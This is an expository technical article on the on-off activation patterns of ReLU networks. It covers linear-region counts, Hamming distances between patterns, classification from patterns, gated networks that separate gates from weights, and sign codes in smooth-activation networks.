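When a layer has at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals $2^N$, and the input dimension no longer limits the number of patterns. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a first layer of 100 units could in principle produce all $2^{100}$ patterns.

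### How depth multiplies regions

The boundaries bend in deeper layers. A second-layer unit receives a different affine function of the input on each side of a first-layer boundary, so its own boundary changes direction there and can cross the input space several times.

Montúfar and colleagues built networks that exploit this. With two units per layer, their building block is $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the one-input example, which rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at $x = 2$. It folds the line at $x = 1$, so 0.3 and 1.7 both become 0.3. If a unit in the next layer switches on when $f$ exceeds 0.5, it is on for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, so this one unit produces two boundaries.

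More units make more folds. Adding $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ turns the function upward again, and $p$ such units with alternating signs lay $p$ segments of the line on top of one another. The next layer can stretch the result and fold it again, so $L$ layers of $p$ units give at least $p^L$ regions. With $d$ inputs, the construction gives each input an equal share of the units in every layer except the last, which cuts the folded space as finely as a single layer can. A network with layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units, each at least as wide as the input, can therefore have at least

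$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the first two layers each fold the space into $16 \times 16 = 256$ pieces, and the last makes $1 + 32 + 496 = 529$ cuts of each, for a total of 34,668,544 regions. A single layer with the same 96 units can have at most 4,657.

CantorNet, the network whose patterns record base-3 digits, uses the same trick. Lewandowski and colleagues show that when the same decision boundary is built from separate flat-sided pieces instead, the number of units roughly doubles with each round.

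Folding also discards information. After the first fold, the inputs 0.3 and 1.7 give every later layer the same value, so only the first-layer gates differ between them. A network can therefore have very many patterns overall while the pattern in its last hidden layer, which is the layer that binarises best, distinguishes few of its inputs.

### How many regions networks have in practice

The folding construction depends on carefully chosen weights. Small changes to those weights don't destroy the regions, as Montúfar and colleagues point out, but random weights may have only a tiny chance of being close to the chosen ones. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum.

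They count sets of inputs that share a pattern. That number can exceed the number of distinct affine pieces, because two patterns sometimes give the same affine function (as happened when unit $C$, with its outgoing weight of zero, joined the one-input example). For almost all weight settings the two counts are close. Their theorem states that, for a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, where $N \ge d$,

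$$\frac{\text{average number of regions in a cube}}{\text{volume of the cube}} \;\le\; \frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of layers, though depth can affect the constant $T$. In an ordinary fully connected network with random weights, $T$ stays bounded as long as the layers are wide compared with the depth.

The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random and continuously distributed, that no two connections share a weight (which excludes convolutional networks), and that the cube isn't too small. It depends mainly on two further assumptions, that the slopes of the units' pre-activations with respect to the input are bounded on average and that the biases don't cluster too tightly around particular values.

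With one input, a unit adds a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero. To add many boundaries, it needs a pre-activation that swings up and down many times, crossing zero on each swing. If the slopes are moderate, frequent swings must be small, and a random bias will probably put zero outside their range. Folding avoids this problem by using slopes that multiply from layer to layer and biases set to exact values.

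Hanin and Rolnick roughly estimate the total number of regions as $N^d/d!$ for $N$ units and $d$ inputs. With 96 units and two inputs, this gives $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$. The table compares the counts for that case.

| 96 units, two inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| All conceivable patterns ($2^{96}$) | about $8 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Folding construction, three layers of 32 | 34,668,544 |
| Maximum for one layer of 96 | 4,657 |
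| Estimated average with random weights | 4,608 |

Training barely changes the number of linear regions. On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near $N^2/2$, dipped, then recovered without growing much larger. They then trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task where extra regions should help. The count rose with the number of points but stayed within a small factor of $N^2/2$ (here 4,608), whatever the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights. When there were too many points, the network mostly failed to learn the labels.

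The theorem doesn't guarantee any of this, since training could in principle produce steep slopes or clustered biases. The regions can also move while their count stays steady. Hartmann (2025), in *Informationflow in Deep ReLU Networks*, describes an early phase of training in which the network changes substantially, then a more linear fine-tuning phase with little structural change.

The description "surprisingly few" also applies only to low-dimensional slices. If all 784 pixels can vary, a network of 96 units has fewer units than inputs, so the bound returns to $2^{96}$ regions per unit of volume.

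*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of patterns over all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1, rather than over a slice. The networks were small MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers and ten output units. The method writes the network as a system of constraints in which each gate is a variable equal to 0 or 1, so that each pattern some input can produce is a solution. Listing every solution takes too long when there are many, so the method adds random parity constraints, such as requiring an odd number of units in a small group to be on. Each constraint eliminates roughly half of the patterns. If some pattern usually satisfies all $r$ constraints, there are probably more than $2^{r-1}$ patterns, and repeated runs quantify that probability. For networks with many regions, this is orders of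 magnitude faster than exact counting.

Using the trained weights also tightened the upper bound. A unit that is always on or always off adds no boundary. When only a few units in a layer are active, the layer's outputs occupy a low-dimensional space, which later units can divide in fewer ways. In networks with a hidden layer of 21 units followed by a hidden layer of one unit, accounting for these effects closed 98.3% of the gap between the previous bound and the true count. It closed 1% or less in networks with layers of nearly equal size.

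### Whether neighbouring regions differ

Counting linear regions treats them all equally, however little their slopes differ. Suppose unit $C$ in the one-input example had an outgoing weight of 0.01. Its threshold at 0.5 would then separate two true linear regions with slopes of 1 and 1.01, but for most purposes the function would be the same as before.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether the regions of trained image classifiers are like this. They found every region along short paths through pixel space that connect shifted copies of an image. To measure nonlinearity along each straight segment of a path, they calculated the area between the network's actual outputs and a straight line joining its outputs at the segment's two ends. If all the regions on a segment apply nearly the same affine function, this area is close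 to zero no matter how many regions there are.

In eight-layer VGG networks and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the number of regions and the area were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27. Gamba and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly random ones, which require a more convoluted function to fit. The area was larger with random labels on at least 99% of paths. The number of regions was larger on 78–100% of paths in ResNet-18, but it fell in VGG, where it was larger on practically none.

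A further experiment used ResNet-18s of increasing width, trained with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions rose with width. The area peaked where the network was just wide enough to fit all its training labels, which was also where it made the most test errors, and fell at larger widths. In the widest networks, more gates flipped along a path but the flips changed the function less. The area doubles if all of a network's outputs double, so comparisons between networks may partly reflect output size. The rank correlations avoid this problem because they compare paths within one network.

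The number of linear regions limits how many different affine maps a network can apply, but it doesn't measure how much the output depends on the gates. The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has only two regions, yet its gates determine whether the output is $x$ or $-x$. If a network has a million regions with nearly identical affine maps, the whole network is close to affine, and freezing its gates would change its output very little.

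The number of linear regions limits how much information a pattern can carry about the input. If a network divides a plane into 4,608 regions, the pattern gives at most $\log_2 4608 \approx 12$ bits about where an input lies, about as much as knowing which square of a 68-by-68 grid contains it. For image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of units, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

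### Distances between patterns

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of gates in which they differ. In a network with one hidden layer, it equals the number of boundaries that a straight line between the two inputs crosses. *ReLU Code Space* (2020), an early proposal to analyse networks through their binarised activations, uses this distance to work out which regions are neighbours.

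In a layer with random weights, the Hamming distance measures the angle between inputs. Suppose that the units have no biases and that each weight comes from the same bell curve, centred on zero. A unit's gate depends on which side of its hyperplane an input falls. In the plane that contains two inputs and the origin, the hyperplane appears as a line through the origin, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The line separates the inputs if it falls within the angle $\theta$ between them, out of a possible range of $\pi$. Each unit therefore disagrees about the two inputs with probability

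$$P(\text{gates differ}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Take 1,024 units and two inputs 30 degrees apart. The expected fraction of gates that differ is $30/180 = 1/6$, or about 171 units. Because the units are independent, the standard deviation of the fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}}{1024}} \approx 0.012,$$

which is about 12 units. Multiplying the observed fraction by 180 degrees gives an estimate of the angle that is typically off by only about two degrees. One bit per unit is enough for this, and nobody has trained the layer.

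The formula comes from work on algorithms in the 1990s. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) gives a version for layers with random biases by treating the bias as an extra input coordinate and using the angle between the extended inputs. Without biases, doubling an image's brightness changes no gates, so the pattern retains the image's direction but not its length. With biases, the pattern also retains some information about the length.

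Comparing the patterns of an untrained wide layer is in effect comparing the angles between the original images, and images of the same digit tend to be similar already. In any decoding test, then, some of a classifier's success on a trained network's patterns may come from the images alone. To account for this, one can run the same classifier on the patterns of the same architecture with random weights, and attribute to training only the improvement over that score. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Göring and colleagues applied to sign codes needs this comparison too.

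Depth weakens the link between how close two inputs are and how similar their patterns are. For example, three second-layer units might switch on when the folded function $f$ passes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three are off at the inputs 0.2 and 1.8, and all three are on at 0.9. Counting the first-layer gates as well, the patterns at 0.2 and 1.8 are a Hamming distance of one apart, while the pattern at 0.9 is three away from the pattern at 0.2 and four away from the pattern at 1.8, even though 0.9 lies between those inputs. *The Space Between* (2025) studies this effect, which can be useful or harmful depending on whether the inputs folded together belong to the same class.

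Chaudhari and Moura also describe a case where patterns alone determine what training does. They fix the random weights of a network with one hidden layer and train only the biases. A small increase in a unit's bias changes the output by the same amount for every input that turns the unit on, however strongly, and has no effect for other inputs. Training therefore changes the output equally for two inputs with the same pattern. As long as no unit switches on or off, training amounts to fitting a linear function of the pattern's ones and zeros. In their simulations, the share of units that switched per input fell from 12.5% with 256 units to 1.4% with 16,384. The patterns don't account for the network's entire output, because it also contains a term that depends on magnitudes and stays fixed during training.

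### Classifying images by their patterns

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) compared on-off patterns to hash codes, the short binary labels computers use to look up items quickly. They tested two properties in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The first is whether each image has its own pattern. If $n$ images occupy $m$ regions, their redundancy ratio is $(n-m)/n$, which is zero when no two images share a pattern. The ratio was almost zero for all the standard convolutional networks tested.

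The second is whether images of the same class have similar patterns. He and colleagues applied simple algorithms to the patterns, including K-nearest neighbours, which assigns an image the most common class among the images with the most similar patterns. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5% for five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. K-means groups the patterns without using labels. After the groups were matched to classes, its accuracy was at least 98.3% for four of the networks and 69.9% for the fifth, a DenseNet. For wide fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, K-nearest neighbours and logistic regression scored around 50%, similar to the networks' own accuracy.

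So the patterns of these networks contain most of the class information that the networks extract, though a decoding test can't show that the networks use it. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to training. He and colleagues found that an untrained network on MNIST already gives nearly every image its own pattern, but they describe classification from such patterns as poor. Their explanation is that a random network may give completely different outputs for neighbouring regions. But K-nearest neighbours uses only the patterns, not the outputs, and the angle formula implies that with a wide random layer it should do about as well as it would by comparing the raw images by angle. Their untrained networks had 40 to 60 hidden units. With 50 units, the estimate of a 30-degree angle is typically off by more than nine degrees, so classification may have been poor because the layer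 was narrow. A random network as wide as the trained convolutional ones would be a fairer comparison.

Jamil's doctoral work at Colorado State University uses patterns to explain a classifier's decisions. The university has embargoed the full text until January 2028, but the public abstract of Jamil (2025), *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, gives the main results. Jamil calls the binarised outputs of ReLU layers bit vectors, a term that *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also uses for the labels of linear regions. The argument for them is that a magnitude mixes up whether a unit takes part at all with how strongly it fires, and that it changes when someone rescales the unit. Bit vectors take up a sixtieth of the space. (Replacing a 32-bit number with one bit saves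 only a factor of 32, so the comparison must involve larger numbers or some further compression.)

Jamil's Quant-CAM method uses bit vectors to map the parts of an image that support a classification. Score-CAM, an established method, does this by repeatedly altering the image and observing the output. On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM beat Score-CAM by 8% on a test that deletes the most important pixels first and by 2% on one that inserts them first, and it took minutes rather than hours. Jung and colleagues had found something similar for class activation maps in VGG16. In both cases, the network still computes its answer from graded activations. The bits are enough to locate the evidence for a class, which is easier than determining how much that evidence should count.

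### Why a unique pattern may not help with new images

If each of 60,000 training images has its own pattern, the pattern determines the image's label, so by the usual measures of information it retains everything about the class. A unique serial number for each image would do the same. A table that lists the label for each pattern would classify every training image correctly, but it would be useless for a new image, whose pattern is almost certainly not in the table.

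Unique patterns are also easy to get. In a random layer of 50 units without biases, two images 30 degrees apart have the same pattern with probability $(5/6)^{50}$, or about one in 9,000. With 1,024 units, they essentially never do. Any wide network, trained or not, should therefore have a redundancy ratio near zero.

To classify new images, a network has to give similar patterns to images of the same class, ignoring many of the differences between them. He and colleagues saw this develop layer by layer in networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, trained on CIFAR-10. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own pattern, and the patterns were comparatively poor for classification. In later layers, more images shared patterns and classification improved. The last hidden layer's pattern was about as good for classification as the patterns of all five layers together. This fits the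 results for binarised networks, where the last layers usually lost the least.

He and colleagues also report that random inputs shared patterns much more often than real digits did, with a redundancy ratio above 0.8, and suggest that training makes regions smaller around the data. Their measurements of region size support this, but the comparison between random inputs and digits is weak evidence. They drew the random inputs from a ball of radius one, whereas a digit with a hundred white pixels is at distance ten from the origin. Biases largely determine which units are on near the origin, so inputs there would tend to share patterns even if training had not changed the regions.

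Some researchers have proposed using linear regions as the basic units for interpreting a network. A region that contains only one training image does not group that image with any others, so any explanation based on regions would first have to identify which regions are similar.

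## Training gates and weights in separate networks

Training an ordinary ReLU network changes its on-off patterns and the strengths of its active units together, because the same weights determine both. Lakshminarayanan and Singh used one network to supply the gates and another to carry the signal, so that they could fix or train each separately. They concluded from the results that almost all the useful information is in the gates. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a classifier can predict the class from a pattern.

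### Splitting the output into paths

A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh give each path $p$ two numbers. Its feature $\phi_p$ is the input value at its start multiplied by the gates along it, so it equals the input value if every unit on the path is on, and zero otherwise. Its value $v_p$ is the product of the weights along it. In a network without biases, the output is exactly

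$$y(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\, v_p,$$

which is the inner product of two very long vectors. The features differ from input to input, while the values are the same for all inputs.

Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden units $U = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $V = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2)$, and output $y = 2U + V$. At the input (3, 1), $U$ outputs 2 and $V$ is off because its pre-activation is −1, so $y = 4$. The four paths give the same answer:

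| Path | Gate | Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to U \to y$ | 1 | 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 6 |
| $x_2 \to U \to y$ | 1 | 1 | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 |
| $x_1 \to V \to y$ | 0 | 0 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0 |
| $x_2 \to V \to y$ | 0 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |

The magnitude of $U$ is 3 − 1, split across the first two rows of the table instead of listed on its own. The path formula only multiplies out the affine map that applies under a fixed pattern, so it holds for every ReLU network, whether or not magnitudes matter to what the network does.

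One of the networks in the experiments has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, so it has $784 \times 128^4$, or about 210 billion, paths to each output. Roughly 150,000 weights determine the values of all these paths, so the values can't vary independently. Nobody computes them one by one, because the usual layer-by-layer calculation gives the same sum.

### The neural path kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The neural path kernel is the inner product of two inputs' path features. A path contributes to it only if it is active for both inputs, and in a fully connected network every input node has the same number of such shared paths. The kernel therefore splits into two factors,

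$$K(x, x') = \langle x, x' \rangle \cdot \Lambda(x, x'),$$

where $\langle x, x' \rangle$ is the inner product of the inputs themselves and $\Lambda$ is the number of shared active paths from any one input node. For a whole dataset, one makes a table of input similarities and a table of shared paths and multiplies them entry by entry.

In the example, the input (3, 2) turns on both units, and (3, 1) turns on only $U$. They have one active unit in common, so their kernel is $(9 + 2) \times 1 = 11$. The input (1, 2) turns on only $V$, so its kernel with (3, 1) is zero, although the inner product of the two inputs is 5.

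*Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) points out that in deeper networks, $\Lambda$ is the product over layers of the number of units that are on for both inputs. Differences between the inputs' on-off patterns therefore compound across layers in this kernel, whereas the Hamming distance adds them up. If two images each turn on 64 units in each of four layers, with 48 in common in each layer, they share $(48/64)^4$, or 32%, of their active paths.

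The kernel describes what a very wide network learns when its gates are fixed. In general, a training step on one input also changes the output on another, and the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much. Suppose that the gates are fixed and that each of the $d$ weights on a path starts at $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random. The derivative of a path's value with respect to one of its weights is the product of the other $d-1$, whose square is $\sigma^{2(d-1)}$, and there are $d$ such derivatives. Products of derivatives from two different paths contain unmatched random signs and average to zero. What remains is

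$$d\,\sigma^{2(d-1)} \cdot K(x, x'),$$

and Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that the tangent kernel converges to this as the width grows. Training then amounts to predicting each new output from the training examples, weighted by how similar the inputs are and how many active paths they share.

They also tracked the kernel while training an ordinary finite network to tell 4s from 7s. On 200 of the images, the labels fitted the kernel increasingly well as training went on. So training reorganises the gates around the classes, which agrees with what He and colleagues found by classifying patterns.

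### One network for gates, another for the signal

In a deep gated network, the gating network is an ordinary ReLU network. The value network, which produces the output, has the same shape but its own weights. Each of its units computes a pre-activation from the previous layer of the value network and multiplies it by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gating network. Since the gate comes from a different pre-activation, a unit in the value network whose gate is on can output a negative number, which a ReLU unit never does.

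Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the value network from random weights in every setting. The gating network was either random and never trained, copied from a trained ReLU network and frozen, or trained together with the value network. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. GAP stands for global average pooling, which averages each filter's outputs over the image. SGD and Adam are two versions of gradient descent.

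| Network and data | Random gates | Gates learned jointly | Frozen learned gates | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| Convolutional with GAP, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 |
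| Convolutional with GAP, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

(In a further setting, the value network started from the same random weights as the fixed gating network, as it does in a normal ReLU network. This changed accuracy by half a point at most.)

The claim about the gates rests mainly on the last two rows, where frozen learned gates recover 95% or more of the difference between random gates and the ordinary network. In the other rows, they recover 86% for the plain convolutional network with Adam, 85% and 63% on MNIST, and 51% for the plain convolutional network with SGD. "Almost all" therefore applies to the best architecture tested rather than to ReLU networks in general.

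For the last row's architecture, they also froze the gates at six points during 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained a new value network with each set of frozen gates. Accuracy was 72% with the gates from epoch ten and rose at every later stage, reaching 79.43% with the final gates. The gates improved throughout training, but about 40% of the gain over random gates came in the first ten epochs.

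The jointly learned gates take values between 0 and 1, so they pass some magnitude information to the value network. Gradient descent can't train a hard gate, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh replaced it with $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, where $z$ is the gating network's pre-activation. With their setting of $\beta = 4$, a pre-activation of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.60 and a pre-activation of 1 gives 0.98. The frozen gates are strictly on or off, so their results are cleaner evidence about what on-off patterns carry.

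### The comparison with an infinitely wide network

In an infinitely wide network, training changes each unit's activation so little that the gates stay practically the same. In 2019, Arora and colleagues used the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network to compute its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 77.43%. Finite convolutional networks scored five or six points higher, and the reason for the gap was unknown.

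Lakshminarayanan and Singh propose that the difference comes from learning the gates. Their finite network scored 67.09% with random gates, well below the kernel, and 79.68% with learned gates, slightly above it. So finite width alone doesn't help, at least in this architecture. In the series of frozen gates, accuracy started below the kernel's and passed it as the gates improved.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is inexact. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) report in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* that the finite network in the original comparison scored 83.30%, three points higher than their own network. The 2.25-point lead over the kernel may therefore depend partly on the choice of network and training method.

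### How far random gates go

Random gates contain nothing learned, yet a value network trained through them reaches 67% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Weights can therefore learn a lot without any help from training in the gates. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, had already studied this case for networks with one hidden layer. Their gated linear unit (GaLU) has a vector $u$ for the gate and a separate vector $w$ for the strength:

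$$g_{w,u}(x) = \mathbb{1}[u \cdot x \ge 0]\,(w \cdot x).$$

Each $u$ was random and stayed fixed during training. For $k$ units and $d$ inputs, the hidden layer therefore maps each input to a fixed list of $kd$ numbers, containing a copy of the input for each active unit and $d$ zeros for each inactive unit. These numbers are the path features of a one-layer network. The output is linear in them, so training is ordinary linear regression and has no poor local minima.

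This simplicity made it possible to prove that a GaLU network can memorise $m$ random examples with $d$ inputs each using about $m/d$ units, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best comparable earlier result, for smooth activation functions, required $m^2/d$. For 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is about 100 units instead of a million. The smaller number is close to the minimum, since a network needs at least as many weights as there are labels to memorise.

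In their experiments on random labels, with too few units to memorise them all, a GaLU network's squared error was about $1 - kd/m$, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A ReLU network, which learns its gates, did better, but its error never fell below $1 - 2kd/m$. With 25 units in the case above, the error is 0.75 for GaLU and at best 0.5 for ReLU. Doubling the number of GaLU units made up for the lack of gate learning.

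ReLU was slightly better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and noticeably better on data that a straight boundary can separate. Both kinds of network failed completely at telling whether a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of −1s. Fiat and colleagues say the two are not equivalent, because using the same vector for the gate and the strength sometimes steers training in a better direction.

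Random gates do this well because they preserve the angle between inputs, so similar images pass through many of the same units even before any training. That is nearly enough for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found a gap of more than ten points in their best architecture, presumably because photographs of the same class are often far apart in angle. (The meta-review of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper at the NeurIPS conference was favourable but asked them to cite the work of Fiat and colleagues clearly.)

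### Does retraining show where information is stored?

The frozen-gate experiment shows that learned gates are much better than random ones and that new weights can learn to work with them. It doesn't show that the old weights held little information, because the new value network trains on the same labelled images as the old one and could relearn whatever the old weights contained. A stronger test would train the new value network on only a few labelled images per class, which should be enough if the gates hold nearly all the information.

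None of the settings keeps the trained weights and learns new gates, either, so the gates' share can't be compared with the weights' share. However, when Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the gating and value networks together on MNIST, both networks contributed similar amounts to the tangent kernel, and they suggest that the two may be equally important for good performance on new images.

In an ordinary network, the weights and the input determine the gates, so any information the gates hold from training must also be in the weights.

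The experiment is even weaker evidence about magnitudes. The value network receives the image and passes graded numbers from layer to layer, so two images with the same pattern can get different outputs. The frozen gating network also depends on its own magnitudes to set the gates in its later layers. Replacing one set of weights with another changes the signal's magnitudes but doesn't remove them.

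### Feeding the value network a constant

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar removed one of these channels. They gave the image only to the gating network and fed the value network an input of all ones. With hard gates copied from a trained network, the on-off pattern is the only information about the image that reaches the value network. Each path's feature is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise, so the output is the sum of the values of the active paths. In the two-input example, (3, 1) and (5, 2) both turn on $U$ and leave $V$ off, so they get the same output whatever the value network's weights are.

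They also shuffled the layers, for example by applying the first layer's gates to the third layer of the value network, and trained a new value network for the new order. The table gives accuracies in percent with frozen gates.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Image input | Constant input | Constant input, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
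| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

This is far better evidence for patterns than the original experiment. A deep network decodes the class from the hard on-off patterns of all layers together, and its accuracy shows that these patterns contain nearly all the class information that a good CIFAR-10 classifier extracts. A lookup table of patterns couldn't achieve these scores, because they are for new images. The value network still has graded activations, but they are all functions of the pattern.

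The evidence is limited to classification, since a regression network with a constant input could output only one value per on-off pattern. The paper also doesn't test random gates with a constant input, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from the angles between images rather than from training.

The result for shuffled layers follows from the kernel, since a product of layer-by-layer counts is the same in any order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues infer that one should interpret only the gating network, not the value network's hidden layers. That seems reasonable for a deep gated network, but an ordinary network has no separate value network to disregard, because each layer's output determines the next layer's gates. When Wu and colleagues binarised every layer of a trained AlexNet, its accuracy fell to chance.

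### Gates that depend linearly on the image

The gating network in these experiments is a complete ReLU network, so its later gates depend on the magnitudes of earlier activations. The 2021 paper removed this dependence with the deep linearly gated network, whose gating network has no activation function. Because a chain of linear layers is itself linear, each gate depends only on how one fixed weighted sum of the pixels compares with a threshold, not on whether earlier units were on or how strongly they fired.

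*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that in this design, the inputs that activate a given path always form a convex region, because each gate on the path is open only on one side of a hyperplane. In an ordinary deep network, the boundaries of later units bend, so the region may not be convex.

Linear gates reduce accuracy somewhat. With a constant input to the value network, the VGG version reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network, and 61.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.4%. ResNet-110 lost 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100. The 2021 paper reports recovering more than 83.5% of ordinary performance, which makes the loss look smaller than it is, since VGG's error rate on CIFAR-100 rises from 26.6% to 38.5%. But a deep linear network used directly as a classifier gets only 37.8% on CIFAR-10, so linear functions give much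 higher accuracy when used as switches for a second network.

Putting max pooling back into the VGG gating network raised accuracy to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100. Max pooling compares magnitudes, so VGG recovers most of the lost accuracy once its gates can depend on those comparisons.

The linear gates were also soft during training, with $\beta = 10$, so their intermediate values may have contributed to the accuracies. Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Switchable Activation Networks*, describe this problem in a related design, which gives each unit a learned switch to save computation. With soft switches, a network can score almost perfectly even when very few switches exceed the threshold for being on, because later normalisation layers often cancel the scaling. They advise judging such networks only with hard switches.

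### Path-based work since 2025

Recent papers mostly use the split between gates and weights as a mathematical tool, which works whether or not the claim about storage is true. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that, for a fixed pattern, the active paths match all the paths of a smaller linear network that contains only the active units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) takes the gates as given and works out how the weights learn, as one can for linear networks. *GLAI* (2025) separates patterns from path weights to speed up training. Treating the gates as given leaves out the harder problem of how a network gets good gates.

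*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) offers some evidence that magnitudes carry part of the computation. It traces a network's output back to the image through the active paths, using soft gates instead of hard ones on the way back, so that paths through strongly active units count for more. The resulting explanations scored better on numerical measures and looked better, and the paper infers that networks organise an important part of their computation along these strong paths. If only the on-off states mattered, weighting paths by strength should not have helped. But hard gates also make gradients noisy, and soft gates could improve the explanations just by reducing that noise.

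## Randomising magnitudes and flipping signs

Most modern transformers use smooth activation functions, which output small negative numbers where ReLU outputs zero. Because these units are never strictly off, Göring and colleagues use the sign of each unit's output in place of its gate. They conclude that image classifiers depend far more on these signs than on magnitudes, but their most striking experiment tests less of the network than it appears to.

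### Signs in place of gates

An activation function is sign-preserving if its output always has the same sign as the pre-activation. Each unit's output then splits into

$$h = S \cdot M, \qquad S = \pm 1, \quad M = |h|.$$

The sign code is the list of all the units' signs. Zero counts as negative, so an inactive ReLU unit has $S = -1$ and $M = 0$. For ReLU networks, the sign code is therefore the on-off pattern with −1 written for 0.

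SiLU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GELU uses a similar factor based on the bell curve. Tanh maps $z$ into the range from −1 to 1, and flipping the sign of $z$ flips only the sign of the output. The last column of the table gives the asymmetry Göring and colleagues measured in trained networks. They took the difference between a unit's average magnitude when positive and its average magnitude when negative, and divided it by the sum of the two.

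| Activation | Output at $z = 1$ | Output at $z = -1$ | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.84 | −0.16 | roughly 0.4–0.95 |
| SiLU | 0.73 | −0.27 | roughly 0.4–0.95 |
| Tanh | 0.76 | −0.76 | about 0 |

We learn less about a smooth network from its sign code than about a ReLU network from its on-off pattern. The signs still divide the input space into regions, as He and colleagues point out, but the function inside each region is curved, so the code no longer selects a single affine map. Sign codes don't work at all for some activation functions. Squaring erases the sign, and softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, is always positive. For softplus, Göring and colleagues suggest taking the sign of the pre-activation instead, though they haven't tested this.

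In vision transformers, the sign code also includes the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to. Its values don't come out of an activation function, so their signs aren't gates.

### Reading the class from the last layer's signs

The decoding test uses only the signs of the last hidden layer, whereas neural path features require the gates of every layer. For each test image, it finds the 15 training images with the most similar signs and picks their most common class. Göring and colleagues ran it on 540 models. These were fully connected networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers, with four activation functions, trained on 1,000 to 50,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They also tested 353 more models of varying width and depth on CIFAR-10. Once networks were wide and deep enough, this classifier's accuracy was within three points of the network's own.

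The gap between a network's accuracy and the accuracy from its signs does not always shrink as the network grows. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a plain network with eight layers of 256 units scored 81.7%, and classifying by its signs with five nearest neighbours gave 80.8%. With 1,024 units per layer, the network scored 82.6%, but its signs gave 78.0%. Adding two more layers of that width almost closed the gap.

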